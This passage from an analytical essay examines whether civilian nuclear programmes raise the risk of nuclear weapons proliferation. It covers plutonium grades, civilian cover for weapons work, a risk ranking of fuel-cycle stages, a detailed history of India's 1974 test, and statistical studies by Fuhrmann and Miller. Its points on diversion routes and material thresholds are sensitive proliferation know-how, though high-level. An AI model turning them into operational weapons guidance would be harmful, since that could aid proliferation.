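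These objections to the 1962 test as evidence are reasonable, and DeVolpi is probably right about what established nuclear powers would choose, since they have dedicated reactors that make better material. A government or terrorist group with only reactor-grade plutonium does not have that option, and a weapon that an army would reject could still kill tens of thousands of people.

The World Nuclear Association calls reactor-grade plutonium "entirely unsuitable for use in a bomb", but concedes on the same page that there is "no uncertainty" that the material can explode. It also says that nobody is known to have exploded any, and that the reactor types which make up 96% of the world's capacity have never produced material for weapons. So the record supports calling reactor-grade plutonium unattractive for weapons. The IAEA doesn't rely on this to keep it out of bombs, and applies the same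 8 kg threshold to almost all plutonium, whatever its grade.

The plutonium's grade also depends on how operators run the reactor. If they take the fuel out early, it contains less plutonium-240, and the World Nuclear Association accepts that somebody could make an explosive device from such fuel. Early removal would be costly and conspicuous in a light-water reactor, which has to shut down for refuelling, but other designs make it easier. Britain's first Magnox power stations, Calder Hall and Chapelcross, show that one station can both generate electricity and make plutonium for weapons. Britain built them for both purposes and used them for both until the 1960s. This wasn't proliferation, because Britain had already tested a bomb before they opened.

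### Trained staff, lobbying and temptation

A state also needs people who can run the plants. Miller notes that a nuclear energy programme trains scientists in physics and engineering that would be useful in a weapons programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, made a stronger claim in his 2005 Nobel lecture, quoted by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE. He said that a country producing nuclear material for civilian use "also masters the most difficult steps in making a nuclear bomb".

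ElBaradei was talking about the production of nuclear material, and his remark would not be true of everyone in the industry. A turbine engineer at a nuclear power station knows little that a bomb programme couldn't learn from a coal plant, but someone who has kept centrifuges running for ten years has experience that the programme lacks.

In a 1983 article that Miller quotes, Holdren described a less direct effect. He argued that a civilian programme could become an "irresistible temptation", because a government that would never start a weapons programme from scratch might finish one that was already half done. Suppose one country would need ten years to build a bomb, while its neighbour, which has an enrichment plant, would need only one year. Both face a border crisis that seems likely to last two years. Only the neighbour could have a bomb in time, so only the neighbour has much reason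 to try.

A country can open an enrichment plant without wanting a bomb, but may be tempted to build one later if its government or the threats it faces change. This makes it hard to dismiss suspicion of the plant by pointing to the government's good intentions. The strength of the temptation depends on how much time the civilian programme saves. An enrichment plant might save years, while a power reactor that runs on imported fuel saves much less if the country can't reprocess the spent fuel.

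Some politicians have had this advantage in mind from the start, even before deciding whether to build a bomb. WISE quotes John Gorton, the Australian prime minister who pushed for a power reactor around 1970. He later said that the reactor had interested his government because it could supply electricity and also make a bomb if the country decided it wanted one. Australia never built the reactor.

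Pressure for a bomb may come from the nuclear industry rather than from political leaders. Miller cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who observed that a bomb may serve particular groups within a state whether or not it serves the state, and named the "nuclear energy establishment" as one of them. Its managers might lobby for a weapons programme because it would bring them money and prestige. But they could also have reasons to oppose one. In 2010 Sagan and Steven Miller wrote that people who run a successful nuclear power industry will want to keep good relations with foreign suppliers and regulators, which a weapons programme would put at risk. Since the incentives of a successful industry could favour either position, they are weaker grounds for suspicion than the time a civilian programme could save in building a bomb.

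### Cover, and designs from the fuel industry

Holdren also wrote that civilian nuclear power can provide a "legitimating cover" for a weapons programme. If a country with no reactors buys reprocessing equipment, other governments can easily guess that it wants a bomb. A country with several power stations can say it wants to recycle their fuel, which makes it harder for other governments to agree on a response. Miller regards Iran as the most recent example, because it justified its enrichment by citing its right to peaceful nuclear technology.

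A government can get some of this cover without owning a power reactor. Khidhir Hamza, who worked in Iraq's weapons programme, recalled that in 1973 it decided to acquire a research reactor, a fuel factory and reprocessing facilities, and to present them as preparation for running nuclear power stations. WISE, which quotes him, adds that Iraq sent hundreds of scientists abroad for training on the same grounds and later put many of them to work on weapons. Hamza is a single witness and WISE is a campaigning organisation. If the account is right, an announced interest in nuclear power gave Iraq cover and trained staff, and counting power reactors would not have revealed this.

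A civilian programme provides only limited cover for seeking weapons technology. Enrichment and reprocessing make little economic sense for a country with only a few reactors, so a request for either from such a country is a warning sign. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import such technology and said that it was for nuclear energy. Miller reports that in each case the United States stopped the sale, at least in part, or imposed stricter safeguards.

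Civilian technology has also helped weapons programmes in other countries. According to WISE, Pakistan's A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations, and his network later supplied enrichment technology to North Korea. WISE also reports that North Korea based its plutonium-producing reactor on the British Magnox design and its reprocessing plant on the design of Eurochemic, a plant in Belgium that served the nuclear power industry.

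In these cases the civilian industry was in Europe and the weapons programmes were in Asia, so a researcher who asked only whether Pakistan or North Korea had its own power stations would miss the connection. The designs that the two governments used to enrich uranium and separate plutonium came from companies that processed fuel. Power stations contributed indirectly, because Urenco existed to meet their demand for fuel.

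### Why a secret plant may be better

In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described nuclear energy programmes as "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". But Miller quotes Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic bomb, as writing that there are "better, faster, surer, cheaper, and secret" ways to get a bomb than through power reactors.

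Scott Kemp made the technical case for this view in a 2014 article, which Miller summarises. A country with fairly modest engineering skills could design and build its own gas centrifuges. It could use them to make highly enriched uranium without a reactor, and the plant would emit almost nothing that foreign intelligence agencies could detect. Most countries that developed centrifuges by themselves did so without anyone noticing. A power programme, by contrast, brings in foreign suppliers and usually inspectors, and it gives intelligence agencies reactors and scientists to watch.

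Iraq is the best example. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor. Iraq then acquired enrichment technology largely undetected, and by the Gulf War of 1990–91 it was probably only a few years from a crude nuclear weapon. In 1983 the CIA had found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". It judged that Iraq could have a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a sizeable reactor, preferably a power reactor. The analysts' suspicion of reactors was reasonable in itself, but it led them to underestimate a programme that relied on enrichment instead.

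Plutonium programmes are harder to hide, but Miller describes two states that concealed theirs for a time. Israel began building a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help in the late 1950s, and American intelligence learned of the weapons programme only a few years later. North Korea began building its reactor around 1980, and the United States detected it in 1982 but didn't realise how well it suited plutonium production until 1984. By the time the United States organised an international response in 1992, the IAEA thought North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

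If a determined government can build a bomb without a civilian programme, selling it reactors raises the probability of a bomb by less than Gilinsky supposed. This is a serious objection to broad suspicion of nuclear power, but it doesn't remove the material link, for two reasons.

First, secret programmes have often used civilian help. If WISE is right, Iraq trained many of its scientists under civilian cover, and North Korea copied a civilian reprocessing plant. Stolen designs and trained staff save time, though perhaps a country could manage without such help, as Kemp argues. Miller adds that a country with an energy programme may base a hidden plant on the technology in its declared one.

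Secondly, a secret programme is slow. After losing Osirak, Iraq worked in secret for nearly ten years and still had no bomb when war stopped it. A government that already had a large civilian enrichment plant could produce weapon material much sooner, though inspectors would be more likely to notice. The civilian route therefore suits a government that wants to keep the option open for years and perhaps use it quickly in an emergency, while the secret route suits one that has already decided to build a bomb.

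A government could also combine the two. NPEC worries that a state with light-water reactors might take fuel from a declared power station and process it in a small hidden plant. If the fuel were fresh, the plant would have to do only the last 29% of the separative work. The state would gain speed, but it would lose much of the secrecy that Kemp and Rhodes see as an advantage of hidden plants, because inspectors count the fuel it would have to remove.

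### Which parts of the fuel cycle carry most danger

The fuel cycle is the sequence from uranium mine to used fuel. A state gains very different things from each part, and the table ranks the parts from most to least dangerous.

| Rank | Part of the fuel cycle | What a state could get from it | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Weapon material, ready for conversion | The rest of the weapon |
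| 2 | Enrichment plants | Highly enriched uranium | Time to enrich further before others react |
| 3 | Reprocessing plants | Separated plutonium | A supply of used fuel |
| 4 | Research reactors | Plutonium, or highly enriched fuel in a few cases | Usually a reprocessing plant |
| 5 | Power reactors and their used fuel | Large amounts of plutonium | A reprocessing plant |
| 6 | Fresh fuel for power reactors | Uranium with most of the separative work done | An enrichment plant |
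| 7 | Uranium mines | Natural uranium | Nearly everything |

The top and bottom of the table follow the IAEA's estimates of how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts. Safeguards reflect the same priorities. The IAEA's main inspection procedures don't apply to mining and begin only when the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

The order of second and third place is more debatable. A reprocessing plant produces weapon-usable plutonium in normal operation, while the operators of an enrichment plant would have to enrich uranium beyond the level reactors need. Anyone worried mainly about theft might therefore rank reprocessing higher. Enrichment is second here because it is easier to hide and, according to Kemp, within reach of more countries.

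Research reactors rank above power reactors in proliferation risk, even though most are far smaller. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the danger depends on the fuel. If a research reactor runs on uranium enriched above 90%, it makes little plutonium, but its fuel is already weapon-grade. Natural or low-enriched uranium can't be used directly in a bomb, but a reactor that runs on it makes more plutonium. CIRUS, a reactor of this kind, made the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

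The table leaves out trained people because their value depends on where they worked and inspectors can't count what they know. A country's position can also change over time. Used fuel from its power stations may sit in storage for decades without bringing the country much closer to a bomb, then become far more dangerous when the government opens a reprocessing plant.

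## India's 1974 test

On 18 May 1974, Indian scientists exploded a nuclear device under the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Abraham and Ramana, two scholars critical of India's programme, call it the best-known example of a civilian nuclear energy programme that turned into a weapons project. The test's relevance to power stations depends on who supplied what, and on what terms.

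### A reactor without inspectors

Canada gave India the reactor under the Colombo Plan, which provided development aid to Asian countries. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement the two governments signed on 28 April 1956, Canada paid for the design, manufacture and supervision, and trained the staff, while India provided the site and the local labour. The design followed Canada's NRX research reactor. India promised that "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" would serve "peaceful purposes only". Plutonium is a product of the reactor's use, so the promise covered it.

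The reactor also needed heavy water, and the United States agreed to supply it in 1956. Minutes of the US Atomic Energy Commission record the sale of 11 tons on top of the 10 it had already authorised. The contract, dated March 1960, limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes".

The 1956 agreement with Canada contained no safeguards, and the fuel terms the two governments settled in February 1960 added very little. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), since declassified, sets out those terms. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but would have to write the report with the Indians. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although both sides admitted that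 nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor.

The American official who wrote the memorandum told Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat, that he thought Canada had no safeguards at all. Williamson said off the record that he completely disagreed with the terms. The head of Canada's state nuclear company had negotiated the initial agreement with Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's programme, and Canada's foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. Both governments now wanted to keep the terms as quiet as possible.

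Three days later Williamson gave a fuller defence. If Canada had insisted on stronger terms, he said, the Indians would have finished the reactor themselves and loaded it with their own fuel. The Canadians feared that it would then break down and embarrass them, so they accepted weak terms to keep their advisers on the site.

### The plant at Trombay

CIRUS started up in July 1960, but India could not use the plutonium in its spent fuel for a bomb until it could extract it by reprocessing. India began to do this in 1964 at Trombay, near Mumbai, according to a chronology by the Wisconsin Project, an American arms-control group. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* puts the output of CIRUS at about 4 to 7 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. At that rate, the reactor would take between fourteen months and two years to make 8 kg, the IAEA's "significant quantity".

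India's separated plutonium built up slowly. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) recounts that Indian physicists did not have enough for their next project, the Purnima reactor, until 1970. Purnima was tiny, with a nominal power of one watt and 18 kg of plutonium in its core. Anyone counting India's facilities would have listed it as a research reactor, but it used fast neutrons, as a bomb does, while most reactors slow theirs down. It therefore served as a laboratory model of a bomb's core. It first ran on 18 May 1972, exactly two years before the test, and the physicists used the results to refine the design of the device.

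### The "peaceful nuclear explosion"

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Less than two weeks before that test, Bhabha had said that India could make a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. The following February he told an American official it would take six months with an American blueprint. Both estimates look far too optimistic given how slowly the plutonium accumulated, and Bhabha was lobbying for a decision at the time.

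Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, but Bhabha persuaded him that nuclear explosions could also help with engineering. In November 1964 Shastri spoke in parliament of using nuclear devices to build "big tunnels", and he authorised theoretical work on underground explosions for peaceful purposes.

Before India's test, weapons laboratories in the United States and the Soviet Union had promoted nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and harbours, though the idea now sounds like an obvious pretext. The IAEA held several conferences on the subject between 1969 and 1975, as an Indian delegate recalled in Frontline's *India must become strong*.

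India's legal case rested on the agreements over CIRUS, which allowed peaceful uses without defining them. India could argue that if an American explosion to dig a harbour was peaceful, an Indian one was too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ruled out nuclear explosive devices of every kind for states that did not already have them, but India had refused to sign it, partly because the treaty did not distinguish between military and peaceful explosions.

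The State Department (1970) rejected this reading, in which India defined the device by its purpose, in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi. The department instead defined the device by what it could do, arguing that the technology for a peaceful explosive is indistinguishable from that for a weapon, so developing one is "tantamount" to developing the other.

India's reading of the contracts wasn't absurd, because the wording about peaceful purposes did not exclude explosives, and one party can't change a contract's meaning by announcing an interpretation years later. But the American position was a much better guide to the danger, because a government can change its purpose overnight while the device stays the same. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, had met the same difficulty in 1948, when a member of the Constituent Assembly asked him to confine nuclear secrecy to military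 research. He replied that he did not know "how to distinguish between the two".

### What Canada and the United States knew

The first clear warning came in June 1968, when Canadian inspectors visited CIRUS. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), citing declassified telegrams, reports that the inspectors found the operators had irradiated fuel so lightly that it would yield weapons-grade plutonium. The inspectors thought India could produce up to 12 kg of plutonium a year, well above NTI's estimate.

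Around September 1970, statistics on India's plutonium production stopped appearing. According to Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, a guide to declassified records, this "blackout" led the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, to warn India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The United States gave a similar warning in a diplomatic note on 16 November 1970, which named CIRUS and the heavy water. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop weapons, but they insisted on their freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes" (quoted by the National Security Archive).

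Both suppliers therefore knew India's interpretation more than three years before the test. In February 1972, State Department intelligence analysts predicted that India would probably call an explosive device peaceful and claim that it complied with the agreements.

Canadian and American officials disagreed about whether India would test a nuclear device and how soon it could. James Lorne Gray, a senior Canadian nuclear official, told American diplomats in March 1972 that there was "no chance" of a test under the current Indian leadership, and that preparing one would take three to four years. Other Canadian officials thought India could produce a device in a year at most. That August, an American intelligence estimate said India would need between a few days and a year, and put the odds that it had decided to test at "roughly even". A month later, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi toured the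 Trombay research centre, saw a wooden model of the device and told the scientists to build it.

After the test, American intelligence officials reviewed their performance and concluded that the evidence in the August estimate had pointed to 60–40 odds in favour of a decision to test, and that nobody had felt any urgency about finding out. A government study of how to prevent or delay a test had reached Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, in September 1972 and stayed on his desk. In January 1974 the American embassy reported that an early test was less likely than in previous years.

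Better intelligence might not have changed much. The embassy had reported in 1972 that outside pressure would have no effect on Indian policy, and officials feared that visible American pressure would hasten a test. Cooperation continued, and a Canadian-built power reactor in Rajasthan began operating in 1973. Canada and the United States suspected the right reactor for the right reasons, but India faced no consequences from their suspicion before the explosion.

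### The explosion and its purpose

All India Radio announced the test as an underground nuclear explosion "for peaceful purposes". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts its yield at 8 kilotons, and the Wisconsin Project at 8 to 12. NTI reports that Indian scientists claimed about 12 kilotons, while independent analysts put it much lower. A yield of 8 to 12 kilotons is roughly half to four-fifths that of the Hiroshima bomb.

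Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the design (not the M. V. Ramana who co-wrote the article above), later abandoned the official description. The museum quotes him as admitting that the test, held at Pokhran, "was a bomb" and "not all that peaceful". According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he acknowledged in an interview on 10 October 1997 that the peaceful programme had been a cover for an effort that sought a weapons capability from the beginning.

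Ramanna would have known what he was building, so his admission is strong evidence about the device and what the scientists wanted, but weaker evidence that the government had a settled plan to arm India. The armed forces did not help decide what the device should do, and according to Burr the government made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. Ramanna said that for the scientists the test was about prestige and that deterrence came much later. The peaceful label seems to have hidden an option to build weapons, which India took up more than a decade later.

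### What failed, and which reactors were involved

The case shows that civilian aid can supply the plutonium for a bomb. The American contribution is slightly less certain than the Canadian one. Kissinger publicly blamed "a Canadian reactor that did not have appropriate safeguards". *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, from the campaign group Artistes pour la paix, calls this remark convenient, since the United States had encouraged India's reprocessing. CIRUS had also started up with American heavy water, but India had been making its own since 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) shows that three months after the test, American officials had still not established whether American heavy water had helped produce the plutonium for it.

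The test also proves that a promise without inspection is poor protection, although inspection alone would not have been enough. Inspectors look for diversion from peaceful use, but India maintained that the explosion was a peaceful use and announced it on the radio. An inspector with full access to Trombay could have reported where the plutonium was going, but under the 1956 wording India would have given him the same answer it gave the Americans in 1970. Canada and the United States would have needed a ban on all nuclear explosives, inspectors to check compliance, and a penalty that India cared about.

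By the 1970s, suppliers were setting stricter terms for power stations. The IAEA recorded that its safeguards on the Canadian-supplied Rajasthan station came into force on 30 September 1971, and the United States interpreted its agreement for the Tarapur power station, which opened in 1969, as prohibiting any work on nuclear explosives. India didn't use plutonium from either station in the test. The stricter terms may have worked, but India had little reason to break them while it had CIRUS.

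The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a reprocessing plant and CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor that generated no electricity. India could have had both without ever building a power station, so the test is not proof that power reactors produce bombs.

India's power programme still gave some reason for suspicion. Nehru's government wanted cheap electricity and self-reliance, but according to NTI, developing the whole fuel cycle for this purpose also gave India the technical means to pursue weapons. Canada's Rajasthan reactor became the model for later Indian power reactors that no inspector visited. On the day of the test, State Department analysts forecast that two large reactors of this kind, then under construction, could eventually make plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons. The danger from India's power reactors seems to have remained mostly potential so far, since NTI traces the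 plutonium in India's arsenal to CIRUS and to Dhruva, a larger research reactor at the same site.

### Whether India could have done it alone

A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2006) calls Canada, more than any Indian scientist, "the true mother of the Indian nuclear bomb". That would be fair if India could not have obtained plutonium without Canada, or could have done so only much later.

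India had some of the ingredients without Canada. It began producing uranium metal at Trombay in 1959, and the 1960 memorandum describes Indian fuel going into CIRUS alongside Canadian fuel. (According to the Carnegie commentary, the United States supplied the half of the first fuel that did not come from Canada, but the memorandum is the better source because it records what a Canadian diplomat said at the time.) India's heavy water came from a plant that Germans had built.

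Williamson's belief that the Indians would go ahead alone is also evidence, but only about a Canadian reactor that was nearly finished. Even then, his government doubted that it would run properly without Canadian advisers.

Dhruva is a better guide to how long India would have needed. Indian engineers were working on the reactor by 1977, after Canada had withdrawn its support. It first ran in August 1985 and reached full power in 1988, so even the first start took at least eight years. The table shows three scenarios without Canadian aid, based on that figure and on the assumption that the test would still have come 14 years after the reactor started, as it did with CIRUS.

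| What happens without Canada | Reactor first runs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Another country supplies a similar reactor at once | 1960 | 1974 |
| India starts building its own in 1956 | 1964 | 1978 |
| India starts building its own after China's test in 1964 | 1972 | 1986 |

These dates are very rough. Eight years is probably too short for a country that had never run CIRUS, because Indian engineers had 17 years' experience with it by 1977. Fourteen years is probably too long, because political hesitation took up some of that time, and the bomb design might already have been finished by the time a later reactor produced plutonium.

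The first row depends mainly on France. The Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* describes a 1951 agreement that made the French and Indian atomic energy commissions equal partners and gave France priority access to Indian beryllium, a metal with nuclear uses. This agreement and France's help to Israel later in the decade make France a plausible alternative supplier, though it might not have paid for India's reactor as Canada did.

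India also had its own motives, independent of Canada. Ramanna said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Raja Ramanna, 1987* that India's interest in atomic energy went back to before Hiroshima, so Bhabha would probably have wanted a reactor whoever offered one. Indian strategists worried about China's repeated nuclear tests from 1964 onwards, according to papers described in The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'*.

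The aid, then, most likely brought the bomb forward, by perhaps four to twelve years if no other supplier had stepped in. That is less than Carnegie's phrase implies, but a delay of this length might have mattered a great deal. Gandhi approved the device near the height of her popularity, after a war with Pakistan, and by 1978 she was out of office. She was also deciding whether to complete work that her scientists had nearly finished, a situation much like the "irresistible temptation" that Holdren described in 1983. A prime minister with no plutonium would have had to begin an expensive project with an uncertain result, and might well have put it off.

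### A typical case or an early mistake

Much of what went wrong was due to conditions in the mid-1950s that later changed. Dawn points out that IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada agreed to supply CIRUS, and Williamson said that nobody was stressing safeguards in 1956. Fifteen years later, the Rajasthan power station had international inspectors.

The test pushed governments further in this direction. O'Mahoney (2020) finds that it galvanised supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the United States and Canada, and Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified the treaty within two years. The test also contributed to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a stricter American export law followed in 1978. *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), published in Foreign Policy, still described India as the "first and only country" to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful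 purposes. If India's case had been typical of civilian nuclear cooperation, one would expect a second example by then.

Abraham and Ramana think an expansion of nuclear power will more than likely lead to more nuclear weapons, and they give India as their main example. One case can't show how likely that outcome is, especially a case that is famous because it ended in a nuclear test, while research reactors that only made medical isotopes get little attention.

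A stronger argument for treating India as typical comes from the 1960 memorandum. Canada knowingly accepted weak terms because it had already put money and prestige into the reactor and believed that India would go ahead regardless. The American official worried that other countries would hear of the deal and soften their own position on safeguards. He expected that if they did so for reactors that run on natural uranium, American manufacturers would press their government for easier terms on enriched uranium, and he doubted that the government could resist.

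The same pressures exist outside the 1950s. A supplier that has half built a plant still loses by walking away, and a buyer can still threaten to go elsewhere. India's route to plutonium looks like an exception, since later rules made it much harder to repeat, but the bargaining that made it possible could happen wherever suppliers compete for customers. A supplier should therefore settle the inspections and the meaning of "peaceful" before the first shipment, when it can still refuse to send the reactor.

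## Whether states with civilian programmes sought weapons more often

India's test shows that civilian aid can lead to a bomb, but not how often it does. To judge the risk, one also has to count the countries that had reactors and never sought a bomb, and those that sought a bomb without reactors. To show how dangerous nuclear power is, WISE quotes Al Gore's 2006 remark that all the proliferation problems he faced in eight years as US vice-president had involved civilian reactors. But Gore was looking only at countries that had become problems.

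The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Nicholas Miller have studied whether states with civilian nuclear programmes sought weapons more often, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Fuhrmann counted agreements to provide nuclear help, while Miller counted power reactors.

### Fuhrmann's cooperation agreements

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists. He argues that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

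Fuhrmann set out an earlier version of the analysis in detail in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. For each country and year, he counted the agreements that had so far entitled the country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He then estimated how each extra agreement changed the chance that a country without a weapons programme would start one at a given time (the hazard). His statistical model, a Cox model, also accounted for wealth, industry, military disputes, alliances, democracy and trade.

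In the dissertation, each extra agreement raised the hazard of starting a weapons programme by 11% and of acquiring a bomb by 12%. Argentina, for example, had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began a weapons programme according to one of the lists Fuhrmann used. Increases in a Cox model compound, so the eight extra agreements would raise its hazard of starting a programme by about 130%. Fuhrmann calculates an increase of 88%, which is eight times 11%.

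The 11% increase per agreement also can't hold for every country, because it compounds. Belgium had 93 agreements by 2000, while the average country had about 15. If each of the extra 78 made a weapons programme 11% more likely, Belgium would be more than 3,000 times as likely to start one as an otherwise identical country with the average number, yet it never sought a bomb. This is partly because the count includes all agreements equally, whether they cover an exchange of scientists or a reactor.

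The size of the effect also depends heavily on the other factors in the model. Without them, each agreement raised the hazard by less than 2%, probably because many of the biggest recipients, such as West Germany, Japan and Italy, were rich allies of the United States that never sought weapons. In the full model, wealth and other circumstances account for their restraint, so the estimated effect of the agreements is larger. That may be right, but the 11% estimate is reliable only if the model correctly accounts for why rich countries don't seek weapons.

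Governments may also sign agreements because they already want a bomb. Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology. To deal with this, he estimated two equations together, one for how many agreements a country had and one for whether it was seeking weapons, and agreements still had a strong effect. This method works only if some of the factors that attract agreements don't directly affect whether a country wants a bomb. One of the factors he used for this was rivalry with a superpower, which is a fairly obvious reason to want a bomb. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the desire for weapons came first.

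The stronger effect for countries under threat fits Holdren's idea of temptation. Technical help makes a bomb easier to build, but a government that feels safe has little use for one. In the dissertation, states in a lasting rivalry with another state were nearly ten times as likely to start a weapons programme, a far larger difference than any single agreement made. Denmark had 55 agreements by 2000 and India had 39, so a supplier who counted only agreements would have considered Denmark the greater risk.

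### Sensitive help and ordinary help

Fuhrmann's broadest claim is that ordinary nuclear help is risky, as is help with the most dangerous technology. Matthew Kroenig had studied a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which means helping a state design or build a weapon, supplying it with weapon material, or helping it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. According to Fuhrmann, Kroenig found that the 12 countries that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues later debated Fuhrmann's article with him in the journal that published it, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

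Fuhrmann had already added Kroenig's measure of sensitive help to his model in the dissertation. Sensitive help made a country more likely to get a bomb, but it had no consistent effect on whether the country started a weapons programme. The total number of agreements still had an effect, though in several versions it was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. So there is some evidence that ordinary help matters too, but it is weaker than the evidence about enrichment and reprocessing.

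Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical aid from the IAEA in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Miller summarises their finding as showing that states that received IAEA aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The agency's aid therefore seems to carry some of the risk that its inspections are meant to prevent. This link too could partly reflect which states ask for help, since a government that wants a bomb has a particular reason to request advice on the fuel cycle.

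### Miller's power reactors

Miller asked more narrowly whether countries with power reactors were more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. He took his dates for weapons programmes from a list by the political scientist Christopher Way. Way counts a state as pursuing nuclear weapons once it takes an important step towards getting them, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology that has no other use. If a state has only considered the idea, Way counts it as exploring.

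Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a nuclear energy programme and did not pursue weapons. They include several in dangerous regions, such as Finland, Japan and both Germanys. This count slightly overstates the evidence in nuclear power's favour. Seven of the 28 inherited their reactors at independence, so Czechoslovakia and its two successor states count as three countries, and another four never put a reactor into operation.

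Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons from 1954 onwards, and ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point while they did so. The weapons programme came first in five of the ten (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan), and the energy programme came first in the other five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Of those last five, only Argentina had a power reactor operating when its weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

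Miller then calculated how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. He counted in country-years, so one country observed for ten years counts as ten. The number of starts in the table below is calculated from his percentages. The last column shows the chance of at least one start over 30 years if the yearly rate stayed the same. For a yearly rate of 0.51%, this is 1 − (1 − 0.0051)³⁰, or about 14%.

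| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Yearly rate of starting a weapons programme | Starts | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 | 5% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 | 7% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 | 14% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 | 6% |

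Countries with working reactors were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme, but countries with reactors either working or under construction were two and a half times as likely as others to start one.

The table explains these results, which WISE calls "contradictory and inexplicable". Three of the four starts came in the 188 country-years when a country was building a power reactor and had none in operation, a rate of about 1.6% a year. Only one came in the 592 country-years with a working reactor.

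An unfinished reactor makes no plutonium, so plutonium from power stations can't explain those three starts. The civilian programmes may have supplied trained staff or cover, or governments with large technical ambitions may have wanted reactors and bombs around the same time. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after the country launched its weapons programme. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that a government building its first reactor deserves more attention than one that has run reactors for decades.

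### How much depends on Iran

The comparison rests on 15 weapons programmes, four of them started in countries with an energy programme. Which countries belong among those four can be a matter of judgement. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975. It suspended the work during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, and started its weapons programme during the same war. Miller calls Iran's classification "questionable at best". Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke instead date the start of Iran's pursuit of weapons to 1974, before construction at Bushehr began.

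Miller's figures also contain a small discrepancy. He names five countries where the energy programme came first, but his rate of 0.51% implies only four starts. One country may have dropped out because he matched each start with the reactors that existed in the previous year. The table shows how the 30-year chances change if these cases are treated differently and the number of country-years stays the same.

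| Decision | Starts with an energy programme | Starts without one | 30-year chance with | 30-year chance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's figures | 4 | 11 | 14% | 6% |
| Count all five countries he names | 5 | 10 | 18% | 5% |
| Treat Iran as having no active programme | 3 | 12 | 11% | 6% |
| Treat Iran that way and leave out Argentina | 2 | 12 | 7% | 6% |

Two defensible decisions remove almost all of the difference, and one in the other direction widens it to more than threefold. Miller reports a p-value of 0.10 for his original figures, which means that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if energy programmes made no difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates, calculated from the 15 starts, runs from about 0.8 to 8. The data are therefore consistent with anything from energy programmes slightly reducing the rate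 of weapons programmes to energy programmes multiplying it by eight.

### Miller's regressions

Countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which could itself make them more likely to seek a bomb. To separate these influences, Miller used regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He measured energy programmes in three ways: whether a country had a reactor operating or under construction, whether it had one operating, and how many it had operating.

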